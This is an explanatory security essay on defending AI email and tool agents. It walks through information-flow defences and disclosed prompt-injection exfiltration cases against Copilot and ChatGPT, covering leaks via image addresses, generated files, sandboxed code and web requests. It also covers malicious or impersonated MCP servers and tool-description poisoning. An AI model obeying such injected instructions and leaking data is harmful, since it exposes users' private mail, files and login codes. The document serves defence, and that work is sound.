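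Prudentia, an agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, lets the user endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, and each needs a call that untrusted text may not trigger, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. Prudentia can also see the labels and policies, so it can take them into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES.

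That figure assumes that people approve whatever a successful task requires. Endorsement also makes more depend on a single decision, because if one of the ten jobs is an attacker's, the user approves that job too. Kolluri and colleagues offer no similar shortcut for confidential data. They prefer approval of each call, because whether to release a secret depends heavily on the situation.

Software could also estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels this way on an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9 per cent per episode. This makes the system more useful, but the labels are no longer certain to include every input that influenced the call.

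Another option is to check the source of each argument instead of restricting the whole context. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches in FORGE, using AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent with reminders of the user's request:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Policy on actions and arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

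The second policy allowed some calls after the agent had read untrusted text, if the user had requested the action and its target came from an acceptable source. With this policy, the agent completed almost twice as many tasks with about the same security. But the comparison appears to use FIDES's policy without its method of hiding data, so it probably understates what the full FIDES system can do.

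### When an email determines the next step

A plan made in advance works best when the same steps will complete the task whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. Sending Friday's notes is an example, because the steps stay the same and only the values change. Costa and colleagues classified about 43 per cent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as data dependent, but only 5 per cent of its workspace tasks.

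Some data-dependent tasks need only a small piece of information from an email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. In FIDES, the quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no" to whether one does, and the planner sees only that answer. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden value that the planner passes to the calendar. A policy can allow this because a single yes-or-no answer can carry very little of an attacker's instructions. The attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but could not use the answer to request a different action.

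CaMeL handles this by writing the alternatives into the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), which shares two authors with the CaMeL paper, tested this approach on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The agents retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models working without this restriction.

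*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted text can influence which branch the program takes but can't add a new one. This still gives an attacker some control. If the program forwards urgent messages to the whole team, a stranger can get a message forwarded by making it seem urgent. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their design needs additional defences against it.

A plan can also change during a task without exposing the planner to arbitrary text. In *Kaer* (2026), agents can report problems only by choosing from a fixed list of failures, and the planner uses these reports to repair the plan. An attacker could send a false report but couldn't attach new instructions to it.

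None of this is enough when the email itself sets out the steps, as in the earlier request to do whatever Alice's email says. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that both CaMeL and FIDES have fundamental difficulty with such tasks. FIDES can open the email, but its policy then blocks most consequential calls. This caused several of its failures on banking tasks, which Costa and colleagues regard as intended. With Prudentia, the user could endorse Alice's email and let the agent carry out its instructions, but would then have to notice anything in it that Alice didn't write.

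## Email assistants that leaked data

A rule on `send_mail` protects a mailbox only if email is the only way data can leave. In the best-known published cases, the data left another way. Security researchers found the flaws in the table below and showed that an outsider could use them against a real product. Each assistant combined the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT, and the other flaws affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which can draw on a user's mail and on files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint.

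| Case | Where the instruction was | Data in reach | Exit | Did a tool call name the destination? | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Anything in Copilot's context | An image in the reply | No | By June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | An email | The connected mailbox | A web request by the agent | Yes | By September 2025 |
| SearchLeak | A link the user clicked | Inbox, OneDrive, SharePoint | An image fetched through Bing | No | June 2026 |
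| ReLeak, image | An email | Whatever the user could open | An image fetched through Bing | No | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, file | An email | Whatever the user could open | A link in a generated file | No | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | An email | Whatever the user could open | A program run in a sandbox | Only inside the program | 17 September 2026 |

### An image in the reply

Copilot answers a question by first searching the user's mail and files and adding relevant passages to the model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider's email can therefore enter the context before the user has opened it. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found in January 2025 that attackers could use this to steal data. The team told Microsoft at the time and published the details as EchoLeak only after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim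 Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the message or follow a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* adds that the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context and didn't depend on specific user behaviour.

The attack sent data out through the web address of an image, which can hold any text, such as a sentence from a contract. A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page that contains it. If the model writes that address into its reply, the browser's request carries the sentence to whoever runs the image's server, without anyone clicking. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model hides data in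 a link and the data escapes when somebody clicks it.

A check on tool calls would not catch this leak, because EchoLeak's data was in the assistant's reply, which ToolFence writes as *r*ₜ. The set of proposed calls, *C*ₜ, could be empty at that step, so the enforcement point would have nothing to refuse. The email policy with its rules on Dana and her colleagues would not stop the leak either, because it permits searching and reading, and the assistant never proposes to send anything. The log would contain a search followed by an ordinary answer.

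EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and users did not need to act.

### A web request by the agent

Radware, another security company, disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, in September 2025. Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources to write a report, and it can also read a user's Gmail if the user connects it. Instructions hidden in an email led the agent to collect personal details from the mailbox and then open a web address containing those details. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware disclosed it.

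Here the data left through a tool call whose argument named the destination, so a rule on a tool such as `open_page(url)` could have stopped the leak. That rule is harder to write than the one for Dana. A fixed list of hosts works for a company assistant that consults four internal sites, but not for a research agent that has to visit sites nobody listed in advance.

A better rule would require every web address the model opens to appear word for word in the user's request or in a search result. An address the model built by adding private details would appear in neither, so the call would fail. The rule would also block some legitimate requests, such as a search on a site's own search page, because the model composes those addresses too. The model's choice of which permitted page to open can still reveal a little private information.

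Where a rule is enforced matters as much as the rule itself. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent its request from there, so a company whose employee had connected a mailbox could not have seen the request on its own network. A gateway in front of the company's own tool servers would not have intercepted it either. Only OpenAI could have checked the request in transit, so the customer's one reliable control was to leave the mailbox disconnected.

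### A request the user didn't write

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis used an attack that required a click to extract email, meeting details, private company data and one-time login codes. The codes make the leak more serious than the loss of email alone, because a thief who also has the password to another account can use a fresh code to log in to it.

TechRadar lists three flaws in the chain, each fairly harmless on its own. One let text inside a link become Copilot's prompt, and another was a timing fault in how the page displayed the answer. The third got around the page's content security policy, a list of the hosts from which a browser may load images and other material. Such a list is the obvious defence against the way EchoLeak sent data out, because the browser blocks requests to servers that aren't on it. But the list included Microsoft's search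 engine Bing, which could be made to fetch an image from another server. The browser contacted only Bing, a permitted host, which then passed the data on. Bing was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Microsoft patched the chain, CVE-2026-42824, in June 2026.

In SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the request and the user only followed a link, so permissions derived from that request would have allowed the mailbox search. Provenance checks have the same weakness when they accept an attacker's address in pasted text. The fix has to come earlier, when the text arrives. An application can treat anything supplied by a link as outside content until the user has read it and chosen to send it.

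Varonis found a similar weakness in the consumer version, Copilot Personal, and called it CoSnitch. Breached.Company reports that one click on a link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded, with no confirmation. The data within reach included the user's connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts, so a flaw in Microsoft's assistant could expose data held by Google. The attack also planted text in the assistant's lasting memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, and such text can influence later, unrelated conversations. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

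### ReLeak: one email and three exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They come from the team that found EchoLeak. That team has been called Cato AI Labs since the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three begin when the attacker sends an email to an employee's company mailbox. When the employee next asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot may retrieve the email along with genuine material and follow the instructions in it, looking up confidential information that the employee is entitled to see. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, notes that the employee doesn't have to open the email, click anything or approve any additional permission.

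Microsoft's filters against indirect prompt injection, which it calls cross-prompt injection, blocked none of the three attacks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot doesn't carry out blunt commands from an email, but instructions resembling a legitimate request could deceive it. This fits the trend towards social engineering that OpenAI reported.

CVE-2026-124115 allowed data to leak through an image address, much as SearchLeak did. Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its reply, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers forwarded the data to an outside server. Unlike SearchLeak, which needed a click to begin, this attack needed only the email. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in June, and Cato began reporting its own findings in late July, so the patch evidently hadn't closed every path through Bing.

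**The file exit**, CVE-2026-124132, used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's background software later processed the new file in OneDrive or SharePoint and followed the link. Antipov reports that in Cato's tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee who noticed something odd in the answer and closed the chat at once would therefore not have stopped the leak.

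**The code exit**, CVE-2026-78501, was the most direct. Copilot can write a Python program and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Microsoft says in its documentation that the sandbox's virtual machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic" and that this prevents exfiltration. Cato's researchers nevertheless got a program to send confidential data straight to an external server. Microsoft also destroys each machine after its session, which removes any data left there but can't recover data already sent out. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same kind of interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that they had the flaw.

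Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft patched the code exit on 17 September, the file exit on 11 November and the image exit on 15 November. The code exit stayed open for between four and just over seven weeks after Microsoft learned of it, and the other two for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not patch the flaws themselves while they waited.

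Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published, but that is only partly reassuring. In all three attacks, Microsoft's infrastructure sent the request to the outside server, so a customer's network records would contain, at most, a browser's request for an image from Bing. Microsoft is much better placed than Cato or any customer to find out whether someone used these exits before November.

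Cato, Varonis and Radware all sell protection for AI agents and have a commercial interest in alarming results. The patches are good evidence that the flaws were real. They are weaker evidence of how often an attack would have worked on an ordinary mailbox, where the assistant would have to retrieve the malicious email from among thousands of others. Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted by Faisal). A similar email worked a year later, which supports this claim as far as the model's susceptibility is concerned.

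The researchers found this by directing AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Criminals can also run software that learns from each failure. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 fixed attacks may do much worse against such software, so relying on a low attack success rate is risky.

### Which check fits which exit

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak all start with an email whose instructions the model follows, but no single rule would have covered all three because the data left in different ways. In ShadowLeak, the model sent data out through a tool call that included the destination in its arguments, so a rule on that call could have covered it. When data leaves through an image or a file, the leak is a side effect of displaying or storing what the model wrote. When data leaves through code, the tool call is permitted, but its argument is an entire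 program.

For displayed output, the check belongs in the software that draws the reply on the screen. Let *F*(*r*) be the set of hosts that will receive a request when the application displays reply *r*, and *H* the set of hosts it permits. The application should show the reply with its images only if

*F*(*r*) ⊆ *H*

This rule has the same form as to ∪ bcc ⊆ *R*, and it fails in a similar way if the software overlooks a recipient. *F*(*r*) must include the servers that the browser contacts and any servers that those contact in turn. If Bing is in *H* and will fetch any address it receives, a reply can reach the whole web through one permitted host. A content security policy covers only the browser's own requests, so it didn't stop SearchLeak.

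Calculating *F*(*r*) correctly requires knowing how every permitted host behaves, and a large company may not know this about its own services. An application can avoid the problem by never loading an image from an address that the model wrote. Its answers would then have no web images, which seems a minor loss for an email assistant. Links also need care because a user may click one, but the application can show the real destination first.

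An email sent only to the user can still leak data. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Under the email policy, a rule allowing mail to the user would accept such a message, since the user is the only recipient and `bcc` is empty. But the message could contain external images, and when the user opened it, the mail program requested those images, which could send data to an attacker. The data could include OneDrive links that let anyone download a file without logging in. Limiting the length of web addresses would not have helped much, because one short address could expose a long document.

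Here the email satisfied the rule on recipients, but loading its external images sent the data to someone else. To prevent this, the sending tool could accept only plain text from an agent, or the mail program could refuse to load external images in messages that an agent wrote. The second fix is more robust because it also covers messages that reach the inbox without going through the sending tool.

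Leaks through saved files are harder to prevent from the agent's side. Suppose the email assistant had a fourth tool, `save_file(folder, content)`, and saved a summary of Friday's notes in the user's own folder. A policy that checks the folder would allow the call. A person asked to approve it probably would too, since saving a document to one's own drive is reversible and sends nothing to anyone. A stricter policy could search `content` for web addresses, but a Word or PDF file can store an address in many places, and the enforcement point would have to check them all.

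The check would be better placed in the background service that opens the file, because that service makes the outgoing request. An operator could stop it from following links in documents or restrict it to listed hosts. Labels would also help if they stayed attached to the file after the session ended. If the assistant had read both a stranger's email and a contract before creating a document, that document would carry the label "untrusted, for the user only", and the service could refuse to fetch anything the document links to. FORGE's history would not be enough by itself, because it covers the agent's session and the request happens outside it.

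When a tool call contains a program, as in `run_code(program)`, the enforcement point can read the whole call and still be unable to predict what the program will do. A rule could refuse programs that mention a web address, but a program can assemble an address while it runs. Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science, implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether running it will ever send data out. A human reviewer has the same problem on a smaller scale when prompted to approve `python3 setup.py`.

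An access control system that can't interpret the code an agent runs can still check which hosts the code tries to contact. InfoQ (2026) describes Microsoft's newer cloud sandboxes for agents, which apply default deny to outbound traffic. A proxy in the sandbox lets requests through only to hosts that the operator has explicitly allowed. The sandboxes can also log in to other cloud services without having passwords stored in them, so a malicious program has fewer secrets to steal.

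This design depends entirely on the sandbox's isolation. Copilot's interpreter was also supposed to have no network access, and the written assurance of this was wrong until 17 September. An operator should therefore test the isolation from inside the sandbox and repeat the test after each change. It is also sensible to assume that the isolation will occasionally fail. The software could apply the confidentiality test from information-flow control, treating `run_code` as an outgoing message whenever an untrusted email has entered the context. This would keep private data out of the program. It would also block some useful work, such as charting confidential sales figures that arrived by email, but data would leak only if both the confidentiality test and the isolation failed.

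An organisation can also remove an exit. Faisal points out that image rendering, file writing and code execution each gave Copilot's data a new way out when Microsoft added them. An assistant that finds and mails meeting notes needs none of these abilities. A default-deny policy with no rules for `save_file` and `run_code` would remove ReLeak's file and code exits. The image exit would remain, because the policy covers only tools and displaying a reply is not one.

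### Attempts and proven theft

Criminals have begun to try this outside researchers' test accounts. Reports in October 2026 described phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI systems, but they don't show that any assistant obeyed. Hidden text in a phishing email may instead be meant to get the message past the software that screens incoming mail, in which case the theft still depends on deceiving a person.

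To prove theft, investigators would need evidence that an assistant had read the message, that a request or tool call followed from it, and that the request contained private data. This evidence is hard to assemble because a log of tool calls would not cover every route by which data left in these cases. The log would contain ShadowLeak's web request, but not the image that a browser loaded after EchoLeak or the link that a background service followed some minutes after the chat had closed. Investigators would also need the records of the browser, the storage service and the sandbox, which usually belong to the company that runs the assistant.

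Some statements that nobody exploited a flaw are stronger evidence than others. Microsoft could have searched its own server logs before making one about EchoLeak, whereas Cato's statement about ReLeak covers only what Cato had heard. Neither rules out theft, and neither is an estimate of the risk for a company deciding whether to connect its mailboxes. Attackers can also use simpler methods than persuading a model, as the fake mail server postmark-mcp did when it sent hidden copies of its users' outgoing messages.

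## Impersonated tool servers

The fake mail server postmark-mcp stole email without misleading a model. Its users' agents made correct calls, and a dishonest program carried them out. Nothing in such a call proves that the server receiving it is the one the user intended. For a call *c* to a server *s*, two separate conditions have to hold:

Allowed(*c*) ∧ Intended(*s*)

Lists of recipients, ToolFence's bindings and CaMeL's tags all concern the first condition. The table compares two real attacks and one demonstration by researchers.

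| Case | Was the call correct? | Was the server genuine? | When the harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Yes | No | While the server carried out the call |
| MIOU, November 2026 | The attack needed no call | No | When the server started |
| WhatsApp demonstration, April 2025 | No, it had the wrong recipient | Yes, but a second server was hostile | When the genuine server sent the message |

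A client has little information to identify a server by. The client's settings list a server on the user's own machine as a command that runs a named package or a folder of code, and a remote server as a web address. An encrypted connection can prove that the client has reached that address, but not who wrote the program running there.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, maintains an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, someone copied that server's code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark later said it had never published its own server on npm, so a developer who looked there would have found only the copy.

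According to Koi, the security company that exposed the theft, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of each email to an address the publisher controlled.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code of a later version, 1.0.18. Its `sendEmail` tool accepts a recipient, a subject, the text and a few optional values, but has no argument for blind copies. An agent writing to Dana would propose a call naming only Dana. The server would build the email, add the hidden recipient, pass it to Postmark and report success, naming only Dana.

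The rule to ∪ bcc ⊆ *R* would allow this call, and so would a person who read every argument before approving it. Data labels wouldn't stop it either, since Dana is entitled to read the notes and no untrusted text is involved. The version number was also unreliable, because the code in release 1.0.18 gave clients the version number 1.0.0.

Limiting the server's network access would also have failed, because the hidden copy left through Postmark's own service, which the server had to contact to work. Snyk advised users to block outgoing traffic to the publisher's domain, but the server never contacted that domain, since Postmark's mail servers delivered the copy.

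The extra recipient was visible in only two places. One was the tool server's request to Postmark, so a second enforcement point between the server and Postmark could have caught it by inspecting the whole request. The other was Postmark's record of sent mail, which Koi and Snyk both told users to search. An organisation could automate that search by comparing the recipients in each approved call with those in the provider's log. This would reveal the theft after the first stolen email but wouldn't prevent it.

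Testing the package might not have exposed it either. A second tool, for template-based emails, lacked the added line, so anyone who tested only that tool would have found nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on how long the package was harmless. Koi describes it as part of developers' daily work before the theft began, and writes that such a tool can be legitimate "for months". Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, which leaves two harmless days at most, and says the package was gone from npm by 25 September. If Snyk's more specific dates are right, a company that refused any package less than two weeks old would never have installed this one. That rule would not stop a publisher who waited months before starting the theft.

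The amount of stolen mail is also uncertain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that 20 per cent of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these 300 downloads represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and one organisation can download a package many times. The publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept sending mail to the hidden address.

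### Malware before the first call

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports an attack that needed no tool call, whereas a user of postmark-mcp lost nothing until an agent sent an email. The security firm Apiiro found two MCP servers on GitHub that posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to the settings of a coding agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent next started the server, the server launched two hidden programs on Windows. One stole data, and the other replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' addresses.

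In Apiiro's isolated test, the malware ran before the agent's first tool call, so inspecting `tools/call` messages would not have stopped it, even under a policy that refused every call. A local server is a program that runs with the user's own permissions, so the important decision was whether to run it.

Apiiro calls the operation MIOU. The 23 addresses built into the clipboard program had received about $49,900, with the first payments in February 2026. These payments are not proven losses, and the two servers may account for little of the total. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) places the two servers among 36 live repositories, which also included trading bots and wallet tools.

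The attackers made these repositories look popular. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had written nearly all the updates. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run.

Asking an AI assistant to find a server may not be safer. Island's *Agentbaiting* describes a separate campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories. In tests for the paper, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up some of these repositories without being given a link. A directory listing is also weak evidence that a server is genuine. Straiker found a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health ring, with fake contributors, listed on MCP Market beside genuine servers.

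ThreatRoundup advises users to add servers only from the vendor's own GitHub organisation or from a registry that verifies publishers. For Postmark, that would have meant following the link in its official documentation instead of searching npm. This rule addresses false names, but it excludes most available servers. UpGuard puts GitHub's curated registry at about 57 servers, compared with more than 16,500 on the unmoderated site MCP.so, where it found between 3 and 15 lookalikes per brand. Verification shows only who published a program, and that publisher may still turn dishonest or lose control of the account.

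### A description that changes another tool's use

A hostile server can also do harm through text alone. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a server's tool descriptions can influence the model before it calls any tool.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to a genuine WhatsApp server and a second server that offered a harmless-looking daily fact. The second server's description contained instructions about WhatsApp. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the model changed the recipient to the attacker's number and included the user's message history. The agent never called the daily-fact tool. Running the hostile server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped, because it only supplied a description.

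Rules on calls can help here because the wrong phone number was an argument to the call. If *R* contained only the person the user had named, the call would fail, as the hijacked email to Dana does. The client asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation showed an unfamiliar phone number, and the stolen history was outside the visible part of the text box. A rule applies to the whole argument, however the client displays it.

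The policy must also name the server. A hostile server could offer its own `send_mail` with a description that made it sound better than the real one. The model might then send the correct arguments to the hostile server, and a rule that named only `send_mail` would allow the call.

Invariant Labs also placed similar instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message. That worked too, but needed more adjustment, possibly because models learn to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. The experiment dates from 2025, so current models may respond differently.

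An enforcement point shouldn't depend on a server's own account of its tools. ToolFence already keeps the definitions it uses for permissions apart from the descriptions the agent reads. An organisation can do the same with a reviewed tool list, which might contain this entry:

```
server       mail.example.com
tool         send_mail
effect       communication
arguments    to, bcc, subject, body
authority    to, bcc
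fingerprint  hash of the definition the reviewer read
```

The policy takes the tool's effect and its sensitive arguments from this entry. If the server later describes `bcc` as a harmless reference number, the model may treat it as one, but the rule on recipients stays the same.

The fingerprint detects changes. If *d*₀ is the definition the reviewer read and *d* is the one the server sends now, the gateway passes the tool to the model only if

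hash(*d*) = hash(*d*₀)

A new or altered tool stays hidden until someone reviews it. The gateway can also replace the server's description with one the reviewer wrote, so the server's text never reaches the model. Straiker recommends allowing specific tools instead of accepting whatever a registry offers, and checking each tool's metadata against an expected form.

The drawback is that even a corrected spelling mistake hides a tool until somebody approves the new text. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the tool's code, so the publisher of postmark-mcp could add the hidden recipient without changing the tool's definition.

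### Servers that change after approval

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the second server showed the user a harmless description at first and changed it when the server started a second time, a switch security researchers call a rug pull. Some clients displayed a description for approval but didn't notify the user when it changed.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change. In August 2026, the official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had published more than one version.

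| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
| A silent change, with the same identifiers but a new meaning or destination | 40.6% |
| A remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Most of the silent changes were rewritten server descriptions, which are usually harmless. The 370 servers that moved to another host are more worrying, although Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations. Neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration would not appear there.

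Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a review at installation soon goes out of date. Kraishan recommends that registries treat a new host as a change requiring fresh consent. Until they do, clients can record the host and the package's hash on first use and warn the user if either changes, though this doesn't help if the server was already fake at first use.

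A server can also change hands without changing its address. OX Security, which sells security software, surveyed 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers with 5,095 distinct host names. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written by one of the company's researchers, reports that 2.3 per cent of the names no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. A client that had recorded the host name would not detect the change, and the buyer could obtain a valid certificate for that name.

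The survey also found that 15.6 per cent of the names led to servers outside the United States, and 0.45 per cent to what were probably personal computers. Such servers matter to a company with rules about where its data may go, but a foreign address isn't evidence of an attack. The company's researcher says the survey covered five registries, but Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three.

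Muncaster also describes a test in which a malicious server asked Claude Code for a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file that typically holds passwords and keys, and received it without another permission prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old model, but a newer one wouldn't change what the permission covers. A rule limited to the first file would have blocked the second request.

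### Fixed versions

The usual protection for a server that runs locally is pinning, which means telling the client to run one exact version. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have protected existing users from the theft, but not people who first installed it a few days later, because they would have pinned the malicious version.

Pinning a server to a single release may not pin the packages it depends on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, describes a pinned server that the security company Corelight observed on an administrator's workstation. Nobody changed the server's settings, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including one for cryptography.

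The program that started one community server ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded whatever versions the public registry offered at the time. Most launches reused an earlier build, but frequent rebuilds raise the chance of downloading a hijacked package, which may be available for only minutes or hours. The servers on this workstation could reach 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, and malicious code in any dependency would have had the same access.

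Corelight then examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would download dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build. This small selection doesn't represent all MCP servers, but it shows that ordinary installation instructions can make a pin ineffective.

As a remedy, Corelight pinned the exact source code of five servers, installed everything once from the lock file, started the servers directly and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their package lists never changed.

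Frozen software also stops receiving security fixes. In one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have chosen that day. Someone therefore has to check regularly for known flaws and approve a new set of packages.

A pin also covers only code on the user's side. The operator of a remote server can replace its program at any time, and the program may never have matched the public repository. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries.

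### Sandboxes and analysis of tool code

If a server might be fake, the user can limit what its program can reach. A sandbox could have kept MIOU's servers from accessing the user's browser data and clipboard, and a network rule that allowed only the exchange's address could have stopped them from downloading the malware. The user has to set up the sandbox before starting the server for the first time.

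These limits work best when a server needs little access to do its job. A mail server has to receive private text and send it to other people, and the postmark-mcp theft required no more access than that.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, try to find out what a tool does from its code instead of its description. In their example, a tool described as writing text to a file also sends its own name and the length of the text to an outside service that collects usage figures. Someone working on confidential code might not want even that information to leave the company.

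Their system, developed at Brown University, works as follows:

1. A program analyses the tool's code without running it and finds every effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or using the network.
2. It summarises these effects in a "synopsis". For the example, this would show that the text can influence both a file and a network message.
3. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts limits for a particular call. The analysis verifies that no effect lacks a sandbox and that the code can't alter the limits.
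4. When a client connects, the server sends it the synopsis.
5. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It then refuses the call or sends it with limits such as "write only in this folder".

The analysis alone would be too strict, because it has to cover every path a tool might write to. The sandbox works with the actual path when the tool runs.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on a real MCP server for software development. They ran each of three scenarios in two versions, one that followed the user's wishes and one that didn't.

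| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The six cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often it would. The researchers also supplied the correct policy in each case and added the hidden data collection themselves.

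The system is designed to guard against careless or confused developers. A determined impostor would be harder to stop, because a false server could send the synopsis of an honest program. To prevent this, Adam and colleagues would require remote attestation, in which special hardware proves that the running program is the one that the tool analysed. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, found even a simpler proof, a record linking a published package to the process that built it, for only 2,122 of 74,101 MCP servers.

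The prototype is poorly suited to both of the real attacks. It restricts network access by domain, but postmark-mcp sent its hidden copies through the same domain as the legitimate mail. To detect them, the analysis would have to show that the server added a recipient missing from the call. MIOU's malware started when the server started, whereas the prototype looks for effects that an agent's call to a tool can trigger. The prototype also handles only Rust programs. Many MCP servers are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyze reliably, and the analysis would probably block more legitimate calls.

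### Security scanners

Since few users can read a server's code, many companies offer scanners that do it for them. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, tested how reliable these scanners are. They collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of the servers as risky, which is too many to help a user choose between them. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

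A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on what it looks for. Kraishan checked 294 of his own scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 56 per cent. He confirmed 93 per cent of the findings about dependencies without a fixed version, which are easy to recognise in a file. He confirmed only 17 per cent of those about code that might let an attacker run commands, where the scanner would have to follow how a value is used.

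Scanners also disagree about downloadable skills for AI agents. *After the Party* (2026) studied three scanners that examined skills for the agent OpenClaw. All three had checked the same 61,990 skills, and for 23,702 of them (38 per cent), at least one scanner raised a warning and another didn't.

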